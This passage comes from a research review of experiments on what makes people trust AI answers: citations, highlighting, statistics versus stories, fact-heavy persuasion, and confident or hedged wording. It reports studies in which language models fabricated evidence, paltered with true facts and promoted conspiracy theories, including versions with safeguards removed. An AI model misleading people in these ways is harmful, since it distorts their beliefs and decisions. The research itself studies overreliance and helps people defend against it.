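| Clickable reference links | Plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting for uncertainty | Plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | Plain AI answer | +0.02 (could be chance) | +0.02 (could be chance) |
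| Text on how AI search works | Plain AI answer | −0.01 (could be chance) | +0.01 (could be chance) |
| Same text labelled as ordinary search | Plain AI answer | +0.04 (could be chance) | +0.14 |
| One bad link among the references | All links valid | −0.02 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Only doubtful statements highlighted | Doubtful and well-supported statements highlighted | −0.34 | −0.49 |
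| 5–35% of users found it helpful | 65–95% found it helpful | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Links raised trust by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation and about half the effect in Ding and colleagues' study. Li and Aral found that the increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine queries, those about jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and government policy on inflation. A separate test suggested that the effect did vary between topics, which the mix of significant and non-significant results could not show by itself because it could have come from chance.

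The inflation answer was wrong. It recommended increasing government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and one of its links went to an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Google's system made both mistakes; the researchers did not introduce them. This is the study's most direct evidence that citations can make a wrong answer more believable. The vaccine answer also mistakenly limited a booster recommendation to people aged 19 to 26, though the article it cited gave a much wider age range. Links had no significant effect on trust in that answer.

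For the other seven queries, Li and Aral replaced one valid link in some of the answers. Five of the replacements were broken links and two went to irrelevant pages. The change lowered trust by 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to +0.01. A single bad link could therefore have cancelled up to about half of the benefit of having links. For irrelevant pages alone, the interval runs from −0.14 to +0.12, which is too wide to show whether they raised or lowered trust. The other links were still valid and the answer's text didn't change, so the study doesn't show what happens when every reference is invented.

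Links raised trust more among people without a college degree, people outside the technology industry, and Democrats. Li and Aral describe these groups as especially vulnerable to a "veneer of rigor". But these groups also trusted AI search less to begin with, so the links may have won over people who were wary rather than careless. The effect of links did not depend on how often someone used AI.

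### Highlighting, helpfulness scores and how-it-works text

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. But in their experiment, they coloured statements green if they had valid references and orange if there was conflicting evidence online, not according to an AI's confidence. They told participants that green meant Google had found similar content on the web and orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant.

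Some answers had both green and orange highlighting, and others had only orange. No participants saw answers with only green, so the study can't show that signs of confidence lower trust. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the averages imply that answers with both colours scored about the same as answers with no highlighting, while answers with only orange scored about a third of a point lower. The orange warnings marked statements that other sources disputed, so this drop in trust looks more like a step towards calibrated trust than a fault in the design.

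The helpfulness scores were random numbers. Their average effect was small because high scores raised trust by about 0.12 while low scores reduced it by about 0.09, again assuming equal group sizes. A favorable made-up statistic about other users therefore raised trust roughly as much as a set of links did.

The how-it-works text, which introduced AI search and listed its strengths and limitations, made no difference on average. But people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it, and people without a college degree became more willing to share them.

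### Why random links seemed to do worse in one study

Ding and colleagues found that random citations scored lower than valid ones, while Li and Aral found that a bad link made no detectable difference. These results conflict much less when we consider what participants could see.

On Ding and colleagues' website, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one until someone moved the mouse over it, which people did for about one in ten cited answers. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average. The published figures imply an average of about 8.25 for all answers with valid citations, about 0.7 points higher. If a tenth of the answers with random citations lost 0.7 points each, their average would fall by 0.07, which is less than the reported difference of 0.27.

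Most of the difference must therefore come from answers whose random citations nobody had looked at. Disappointment from earlier checks probably didn't cause it, since trust did not fall significantly after them. The most likely explanation is that the 87 people with random citations happened to be a little less trusting than the 110 with valid ones, or asked questions that produced less satisfying answers. The analysis would not account for this because it treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

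In Li and Aral's study, broken links looked normal until someone clicked them. Participants who were shown links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than those who weren't, but clicked only 0.33 more times per page on average. They spent the most time on the first answer, yet those who happened to get a broken link there did not trust that answer significantly less.

A false citation should therefore be about as persuasive as a true one when readers don't open either, because readers can't tell the two apart. This no longer holds if they open the source, or if the visible part of the citation reveals the problem, such as a web address unrelated to the question. Neither study properly tested what happens when people open the source.

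### What happens when the answer is wrong and the sources are good

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied decisions as well as ratings. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of them the participant ended up with the same wrong answer. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources and found the mistake.

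In the main experiment, 308 Americans each answered eight two-choice questions with help from an AI called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict Theta when it was wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

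| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers followed | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | +5.2 points | +3.0 points |
| Correct final answers | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

With the answer alone, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions with tempting wrong answers. Adding sources made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. Explanations made them follow both more often. (The rise for wrong answers was under 5 points, so as in Palod and colleagues' study, the harm is less certain than the general increase in acceptance.)

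Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the two columns that include an explanation are closer to ordinary use than the other two. Adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 5.9 points when there was an explanation, compared with 10 points when there wasn't. Removing the explanation would further lower agreement with wrong answers, but people would also reject more right ones. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, an explanation with sources would lead to more correct decisions than sources alone whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

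When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants followed its answer less often if it included sources, yet they rated the answer as better justified (3.9 rather than 2.8 on a seven-point scale). Their confidence in their own final answers also rose, from 4.9 to 5.4. Judging by the ratings alone, sources would have seemed to make the wrong answers more convincing. Ding and colleagues collected only ratings of this kind, as did Li and Aral, so their results may not carry over to people's decisions.

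Kim and colleagues recorded whether people opened at least one of the sources cited in an answer. Of the 308 participants, 189 never did. Participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that had any, compared with 64% in the sessions with 16 people, where a researcher was watching.

| Correct final answers | No sources given | Sources given but not opened | Sources opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
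| Theta was wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

People who opened a source did better, especially when Theta was wrong, where their advantage was 12.8 points. But they chose to open it, and they may also read more carefully or know more, so the advantage might be different if everyone opened the sources. Many participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because a source contradicted it, so at least some of the advantage probably came from opening the source. Still, when Theta was wrong, people who opened accurate and relevant sources gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

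Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One explanation from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants could have refuted such answers without opening a source, but they still followed 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three questions had these contradictions, and the researchers did not add them on purpose, so those questions may have been easier to get right.

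### When people choose what to ask

In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (2026), Wang studied conversations in which American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. Software measured features of ChatGPT's replies, including authority cues, positive tone and richness of meaning. Participants then rated how credible the claims and the replies were.

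Participants' credibility ratings depended mainly on their own characteristics. People who accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger found the information more credible. Positive tone and richness of meaning were also associated with higher credibility. Wang does not list authority cues among the features associated with credibility, and reports only that they were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes to climate change.

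Wang's result doesn't contradict the experiments, because Wang measured the authority cues in each conversation and did not assign them at random. ChatGPT's replies depend partly on what people ask, so if sceptics are more likely to demand sources, their conversations will contain more authority cues and also get lower credibility ratings. That could hide a real benefit of the cues. The study suggests that, on a subject where people already hold strong views, those views matter more than how the AI presents its evidence. In one similar result, Li and Aral found that links had no significant effect on trust in the answers about climate change, immigration or gun control.

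### How often AI citations fail

The practical danger depends on how often AI systems cite sources that don't support their claims. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, give a rate of about 25% for ChatGPT. They appear to take this figure from a 2025 article by Zhang and Zhao in *JMIR Medical Education*, and they don't say which version of ChatGPT it describes or what kinds of question people asked.

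Two of the nine answers Li and Aral collected from Google in January 2024 had references they judged faulty, which is a similar rate but from a very small sample. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that all the sources they collected from Perplexity, an AI search engine, in summer 2024 were real and relevant, although they could not verify every statement in them. These are all older systems, and the researchers applied different standards. Even a relevant source can fail to support the sentence it is cited for, or can support it but be wrong itself.

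Sohn and colleagues also ran an experiment with six participants in which some citations matched the answer and others were clearly unrelated. After looking at the source, participants accepted 58% of answers with matching citations and 16% of those with unrelated ones. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the difference is in the direction one would expect when people check the sources.

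Most people don't open the sources an answer cites. Suppose that 25 of every 100 cited answers rest on a source that doesn't support them, and that readers open sources as often as they did in Kim and colleagues' main experiment, whether or not the source is sound. They would open a source for six or seven of those 25 answers and accept the other 18 or 19 without checking.

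## Do statistics, formulas and longer explanations persuade more than examples?

An explanation can cite evidence found elsewhere or include the evidence itself, as statistics, formulas, examples or stories. Suppose an AI gives a fuller defence of its wrong answer that Mercury is hotter than Venus. It could add the facts that Mercury is on average 58 million kilometres from the Sun and Venus is 108 million, so Mercury gets about three and a half times as much sunlight per square metre. It could repeat in different words that closer planets receive more heat. Or it could look more rigorous by quoting the formula for how sunlight weakens with distance, without calculating anything from it. Most experiments change two or three of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one persuaded people.

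### Statistics and stories

Researchers have argued for decades about whether numbers or stories persuade better. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* defines statistical arguments as those that give facts, often summarising many people's experience, and narrative arguments as those that typically tell one person's story. In a 1997 meta-analysis, Allen and Preiss combined the results of many experiments and concluded that statistics persuade better. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed those data along with 29 other data sets in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. They calculated both the average effect and the range in which a new study's result should fall 95% of the time.

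| More persuasive version, on average | Comparisons | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics rather than a story | 16 | 0.044 | −0.051 to 0.139 | −0.307 to 0.385 |
| A story rather than a non-narrative message | 34 | 0.067 | 0.028 to 0.105 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
| Strong rather than weak arguments | 13 | 0.190 | 0.109 to 0.268 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
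| More rather than less evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.182 to 0.268 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

Statistics had a small advantage over stories, roughly the difference between 52% and 48% of people agreeing, and it could be chance. The last column shows that either could be clearly more persuasive in a particular study. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2023) had far more data, with 65 comparisons and 13,113 participants. It found a correlation of 0.016 between evidence type and persuasion (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.045), which rules out all but a tiny average difference.

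Larger effects reported for stories usually come from comparisons with something other than statistics. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, report correlations of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes. But as O'Keefe and Hoeken point out, they compared people who received a story with people who received no message or an irrelevant one, so their result shows that stories persuade people but not that they do so better than statistics.

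An average near zero could mean that statistics persuade more in some conditions and stories in others. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), another meta-analysis, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more. It suggests that beliefs and attitudes depend more on thinking, and intentions more on feeling. Oschatz and Marker's *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (2020) found a partly different pattern. Across 14 studies, stories changed both attitudes and intentions more than non-narrative messages did, including at later follow-ups, but made no difference to beliefs. Their explanation is that people absorbed in a story come up with fewer counterarguments.

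Emotional involvement may also affect whether stories or statistics persuade more. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes had more influence when the issue involved a severe threat, people's health or the participants themselves. Statistics were more persuasive when people were less emotionally involved. Xu found an advantage for stories in health messages that recommended prevention. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories about the environment made people see more risk and intend to do more about it, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on conditions such as whether the figures were local.

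If these patterns hold for AI, statistics should persuade people on exam questions, where they judge whether something is true and have little emotional stake. That fits Fan and colleagues' results, although they compared statistics with general concepts, not stories. Someone asking an AI about a lump they have just found might respond more to a story about another patient than to statistics.

Even so, such conditions don't reliably predict the result in any single case. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 93 average effects under specific conditions, and for 90 of them a new study could plausibly find an effect in either direction. For example, in *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, people supported licensing a product called BenoZenad slightly more after reading a non-narrative text than after reading a narrative one (63.1 versus 58.4).

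### Explanations that show similar cases

An example in an AI explanation can be a story or a case similar to the one the AI is judging. Many earlier experiments used classifiers, programs that sort images or texts into categories. A classifier can justify its answer by showing similar cases from the category it chose.

*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) compared three styles of reasoning. Inductive explanations generalise from examples, deductive ones apply a general rule to the case, and abductive ones give the most likely reason for what people can see. In one study, 659 people identified handwritten digits with an AI's help, and in the other, 665 judged the sentiment of written reviews. Each person saw one style of explanation or none.

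Cau and colleagues found that inductive explanations led people to rely too much on the AI in both tasks and were the most persuasive style, even when the AI was wrong. The effects of the other two styles varied with the task and with how uncertain the AI was. People relied mainly on the image or review itself, so explanations were a secondary influence.

Examples may mislead people here because when a classifier misreads a nine as a four, there are probably real fours that look similar, and the comparison makes the mistake seem reasonable. Cau and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues in which examples made an AI's errors seem less wrong. But the result may not apply to examples in a chatbot's answer, because people can't inspect an anecdote the way they can inspect a picture of a digit.

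### More facts

Increasing the amount of evidence persuades people more reliably than changing the kind. Of the 30 choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, the amount of evidence was one of only two for which a new study should nearly always favour the same side. Its correlation with persuasion was 0.225, roughly the difference between 61% and 39% of people agreeing. However, messages with more evidence also tend to be longer and look better researched.

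Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied the amount of information in AI conversations. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

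The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, drawing out the person's views before arguing, and presenting plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction's 8.3. None of the others, including storytelling, beat the basic instruction by more than 1.4 points. Appealing to moral values and drawing out people's views did worse than the basic instruction.

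To see whether facts explained this, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in the conversations, and it found 466,769. Its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, persuasion was about 0.30 points higher for each additional claim per conversation. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between all the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had refined for public use.

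Other calculations from the published figures suggest that extra claims explain most of one gain in persuasion but little of another. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims instead of the usual 5.6 and shifted opinions by 15.9 points instead of 9.4. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the extra 6.5 points. In another test, the researchers had open models write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points but only 1.15 claims, which would account for less than 0.4 points, so something else about the chosen replies must have produced most of the gain.

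The experiments also can't show that facts alone caused the rest of the persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the instructions given to the model but not the number of claims it made, and a model told to use facts may also write longer replies or sound more like an expert. Across instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, with a wide 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

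The added facts were also less reliable. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 81% of all claims as accurate, meaning it scored them above 50 out of 100. The most persuasive models were less accurate when told to use facts.

| Share of claims that were accurate | Told to use facts | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
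| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

In the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the models' inaccuracy was a by-product of making so many claims, not a reason they persuaded people. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

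A single written explanation would probably have less effect than these conversations. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The issues were matters of opinion with no right answer, so the experiments measured persuasion but not overreliance.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might surpass elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in a comparison that included four world debating champions.

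### True and false facts

If people respond to facts they can't check, false ones should be as persuasive as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. An AI fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false.

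The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o.

| | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

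In the first two experiments, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against a person's theory, but large changes toward the truth were more common. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7% of those who heard arguments for it moved that far toward it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation.

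Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by nearly two thirds and left its ability to refute them about the same. This was partly because the AI failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect.

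The AI made about 12 substantive claims per conversation with or without this instruction, so a drop in the number of facts is unlikely to explain the result. This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues, who found no sign that inaccurate claims added anything, but the two results are compatible if false claims help mainly when true ones are scarce. Plenty of facts support each side of a debate about taxes, but very few support the idea that governments spray the public with mind-controlling chemicals. The instruction may also have changed the AI's tone.

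Accurate claims can still mislead. Costello and colleagues ranked the conversations in which the AI promoted a theory by how accurate its claims were. In the most accurate quarter, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. They call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The Mercury example also does this. Its distances are correct, but it leaves out Venus's atmosphere, so a reader who checked each fact would find no errors.

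The fourth experiment allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points (41% of its claims were false), Grok 4 by 21 points (82% false) and Gemini 3 Pro by 16 points (89% false). Claude Opus 4.6 was the most persuasive of the three and had the lowest share of false claims, but the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

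Participants in that experiment also drafted a social media post. The share who would publicly post in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard arguments against it. After they heard arguments for it, the share rose by at most 8.8 points with any model, and that rise could be due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe.

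In the first two experiments, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and no more biased, when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. But in the paper's combined analysis of all four experiments, people gave the AI higher ratings when it argued against the theories. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the changes in belief are better evidence than the ratings.

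### More words

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations shown to 179 of their 301 participants. These 179 read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies, of about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the AI was.

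Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no reasons, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But they didn't get any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that someone would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for someone guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference.

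Steyvers and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to length, but their short explanations also gave fewer reasons, because they had told the model to use as few words as possible. For a question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, a long explanation said why the carts have the same velocity and ruled out two of the other options, while the matching short one covered only velocity. The experiment shows that people gain confidence from longer explanations even when these don't help them judge the answer, but it doesn't show that adding words without adding reasons would have the same effect.

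A meta-analysis by Choi and colleagues has the same problem. It found that longer environmental messages influenced behavioural outcomes more than shorter ones, but it compared messages from different studies, and the longer ones may also have contained more evidence. A better test of length would add only sentences that repeat what the explanation has already said.

### The look of rigour

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, came closer to separating the appearance of rigour from actual rigour. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that people there were too impressed by mathematics. He asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two pieces of research from 0 to 100, based on their abstracts. One was about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers.

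Eriksson chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence at the end about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

| Field of degree | People | Rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 (could be chance) |
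| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The equation raised ratings among people with degrees in the humanities, social science and other fields such as education, but not among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson also counts medical graduates as unaffected, but there were only 16 of them, and the data are compatible with a gain of 10 points. The effect was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

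But besides showing an equation, the added sentence told readers that the researchers had built a model, which would be a reasonable ground for a higher rating if true. Eriksson did not test the same sentence without the equation, so the equation itself may not have caused the higher ratings. Fan and colleagues' results don't resolve this, because equations appeared in both their most and least persuasive combinations.

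Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training can't evaluate the equation, but he notes that science graduates may differ from others in ways besides their training. He cites a similar experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts. Neuroscientists found that it made the explanations no better, and sometimes worse.

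## Does confident or fluent wording stop people from noticing errors?

The equation in Eriksson's experiment impressed people who couldn't evaluate it, and ordinary wording might do the same. An AI can give its wrong answer about the hottest planet as "It's definitely Mercury", or it can hedge (signal doubt) by saying "I'm not sure, but it might be Mercury". Psychologists have two explanations for why the confident version might convince more people. One is the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that people who sound sure know what they are talking about. The other is processing fluency, the ease with which someone takes in information, which people tend to treat as a sign that the information is true.

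*Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) tested the effect of confidence. People compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates were more extreme than the results justified, but people tended to prefer that adviser and to credit them with more knowledge. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested the effect of ease of reading by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true more often.

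Trusting fluent and confident wording works fairly well between humans, but Ibrahim and colleagues pointed out that a language model can sound just as fluent and confident when it is wrong.

### Eloquent and curt chatbots

*ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a research news page from Radboud University, describes a study in which users rated an eloquent AI that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Eloquence may have made up for the errors, but users who noticed neither the difference in style nor the difference in accuracy would also have rated the two equally. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would also need to test an eloquent system with correct answers and a curt one with wrong answers.

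Fluent text doesn't always seem more believable. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) compared human writing with text from the kind of language model behind ChatGPT. People found the AI text clearer and more engaging but didn't rate it as more competent or trustworthy. The human text may already have been fluent enough that extra fluency made no difference.

### Errors planted in moral reasoning

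These studies asked people to rate what they read, so they can't show whether anyone overlooked a mistake. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked about mistakes directly. Each of their 800 American participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label in an existing collection of moral scenarios, and half contradicted it.

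The researchers took pieces of reasoning that reviewers had judged sound, left some unchanged, and introduced one error into each of the others. The error was a missing step, a contradiction, or an invented detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. The researchers also varied the tone at random. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones "definitely" and "it is evident that". The three versions were almost the same length.

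Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
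| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught most contradictions and invented details but overlooked about three in five missing steps. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they have to work out that a step is missing. Some may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Missing steps were the most common error Park and colleagues found in ordinary explanations from six AI models, so people may be worst at spotting the errors they meet most often.

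Confident wording made people less likely to report an error.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues estimate a logistic regression coefficient of −0.49 for confident rather than neutral wording, which multiplies the odds of reporting an error by about 0.61. For someone with a 40% chance of reporting an error, confident wording would lower that chance to 29%. The effect looks smaller in the raw percentages. Reporting fell by 6.5 percentage points from neutral to confident wording, a difference that on its own could be chance, and by 9.9 points from hedged to confident wording.

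Some of that drop may be in false alarms, where people reported errors in sound explanations. The percentages in the second table average about 46%, but people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations, so the table must include sound explanations too. If confident wording cuts the odds of reporting an error equally for flawed and sound explanations, false alarms would fall from 15.5% to about 10%. In that case, readers would be less willing to report errors but might still notice them just as well. However, Park and colleagues found the largest effect on missing steps, which suggests that the drop wasn't only due to less willingness to report errors.

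The paper emphasises that confident wording reduced error detection but left agreement and trust largely unchanged. However, any change would have been too small for this study to detect. People who missed an error rated their agreement 0.78 points higher and their trust 1.13 points higher than people who caught one. If confident wording makes one more person in ten miss an error, average agreement should rise by about 0.08 and trust by about 0.11. The actual differences between hedged and confident wording were 0.08 and 0.14. These results are consistent with people trusting the system a little more after missing an error, but they can't confirm it.

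The verdict mattered far more than the tone. When the reasoning was sound, average agreement was 5.86 for verdicts that matched the label and 2.54 for verdicts that contradicted it. When the verdict was wrong, people also reported errors more often, with the rate rising from 55% to 82% for contradictions, from 51% to 78% for invented details, from 31% to 48% for missing steps, and from 4% to 27% for reasoning with no planted error. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants assumed the reasoning was flawed because they disagreed with the verdict. That isn't unreasonable, since an argument with a wrong conclusion probably contains an error.

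The worst outcome is missing an error and still rating agreement or trust at 5 or more. This happened in 27.5% of cases with a missing step, 14.5% with a contradiction and 13.0% with an invented detail. An appendix gives 42% and 35% for missing steps, depending on the verdict, which is inconsistent with the 27.5% figure. Half of the verdicts were right, so many of these people agreed with a correct verdict after reading a flawed argument for it.

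AI checkers had similar trouble with missing steps. When Park and colleagues asked a model only whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of the errors and raised false alarms on 20% of the sound explanations. Giving it definitions of the three errors raised detection to 79% with no more false alarms. Also telling it to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The definitions made the model better at telling flawed reasoning from sound, while the last instruction mostly made it more likely to report an error whether or not there was one. Hedging could likewise make human readers better at spotting flawed reasoning, or just more likely to doubt any explanation.

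### Hedged answers to medical questions

A few words of doubt can make people much less likely to rely on an AI's answer when they have little other information. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question after different opening phrases. They relied on it 96% of the time after "I am certain it's" and 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Small differences in wording seemed to matter too. People relied on the answer 80% of the time after "I'm pretty certain it's" but 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's". That last difference may be chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase.

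Hedging had a much smaller effect on full answers with sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up anything they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, half of them wrong. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

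| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by about 9. General hedges had smaller effects on both, which could be due to chance. Because exactly half of the AI's answers were wrong, the changes with first-person hedges imply that people followed wrong answers roughly 15 points less often and right ones about as often as before. This calculation is approximate because the published percentages come from a statistical model, not raw counts. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the gain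 in accuracy to less overreliance.

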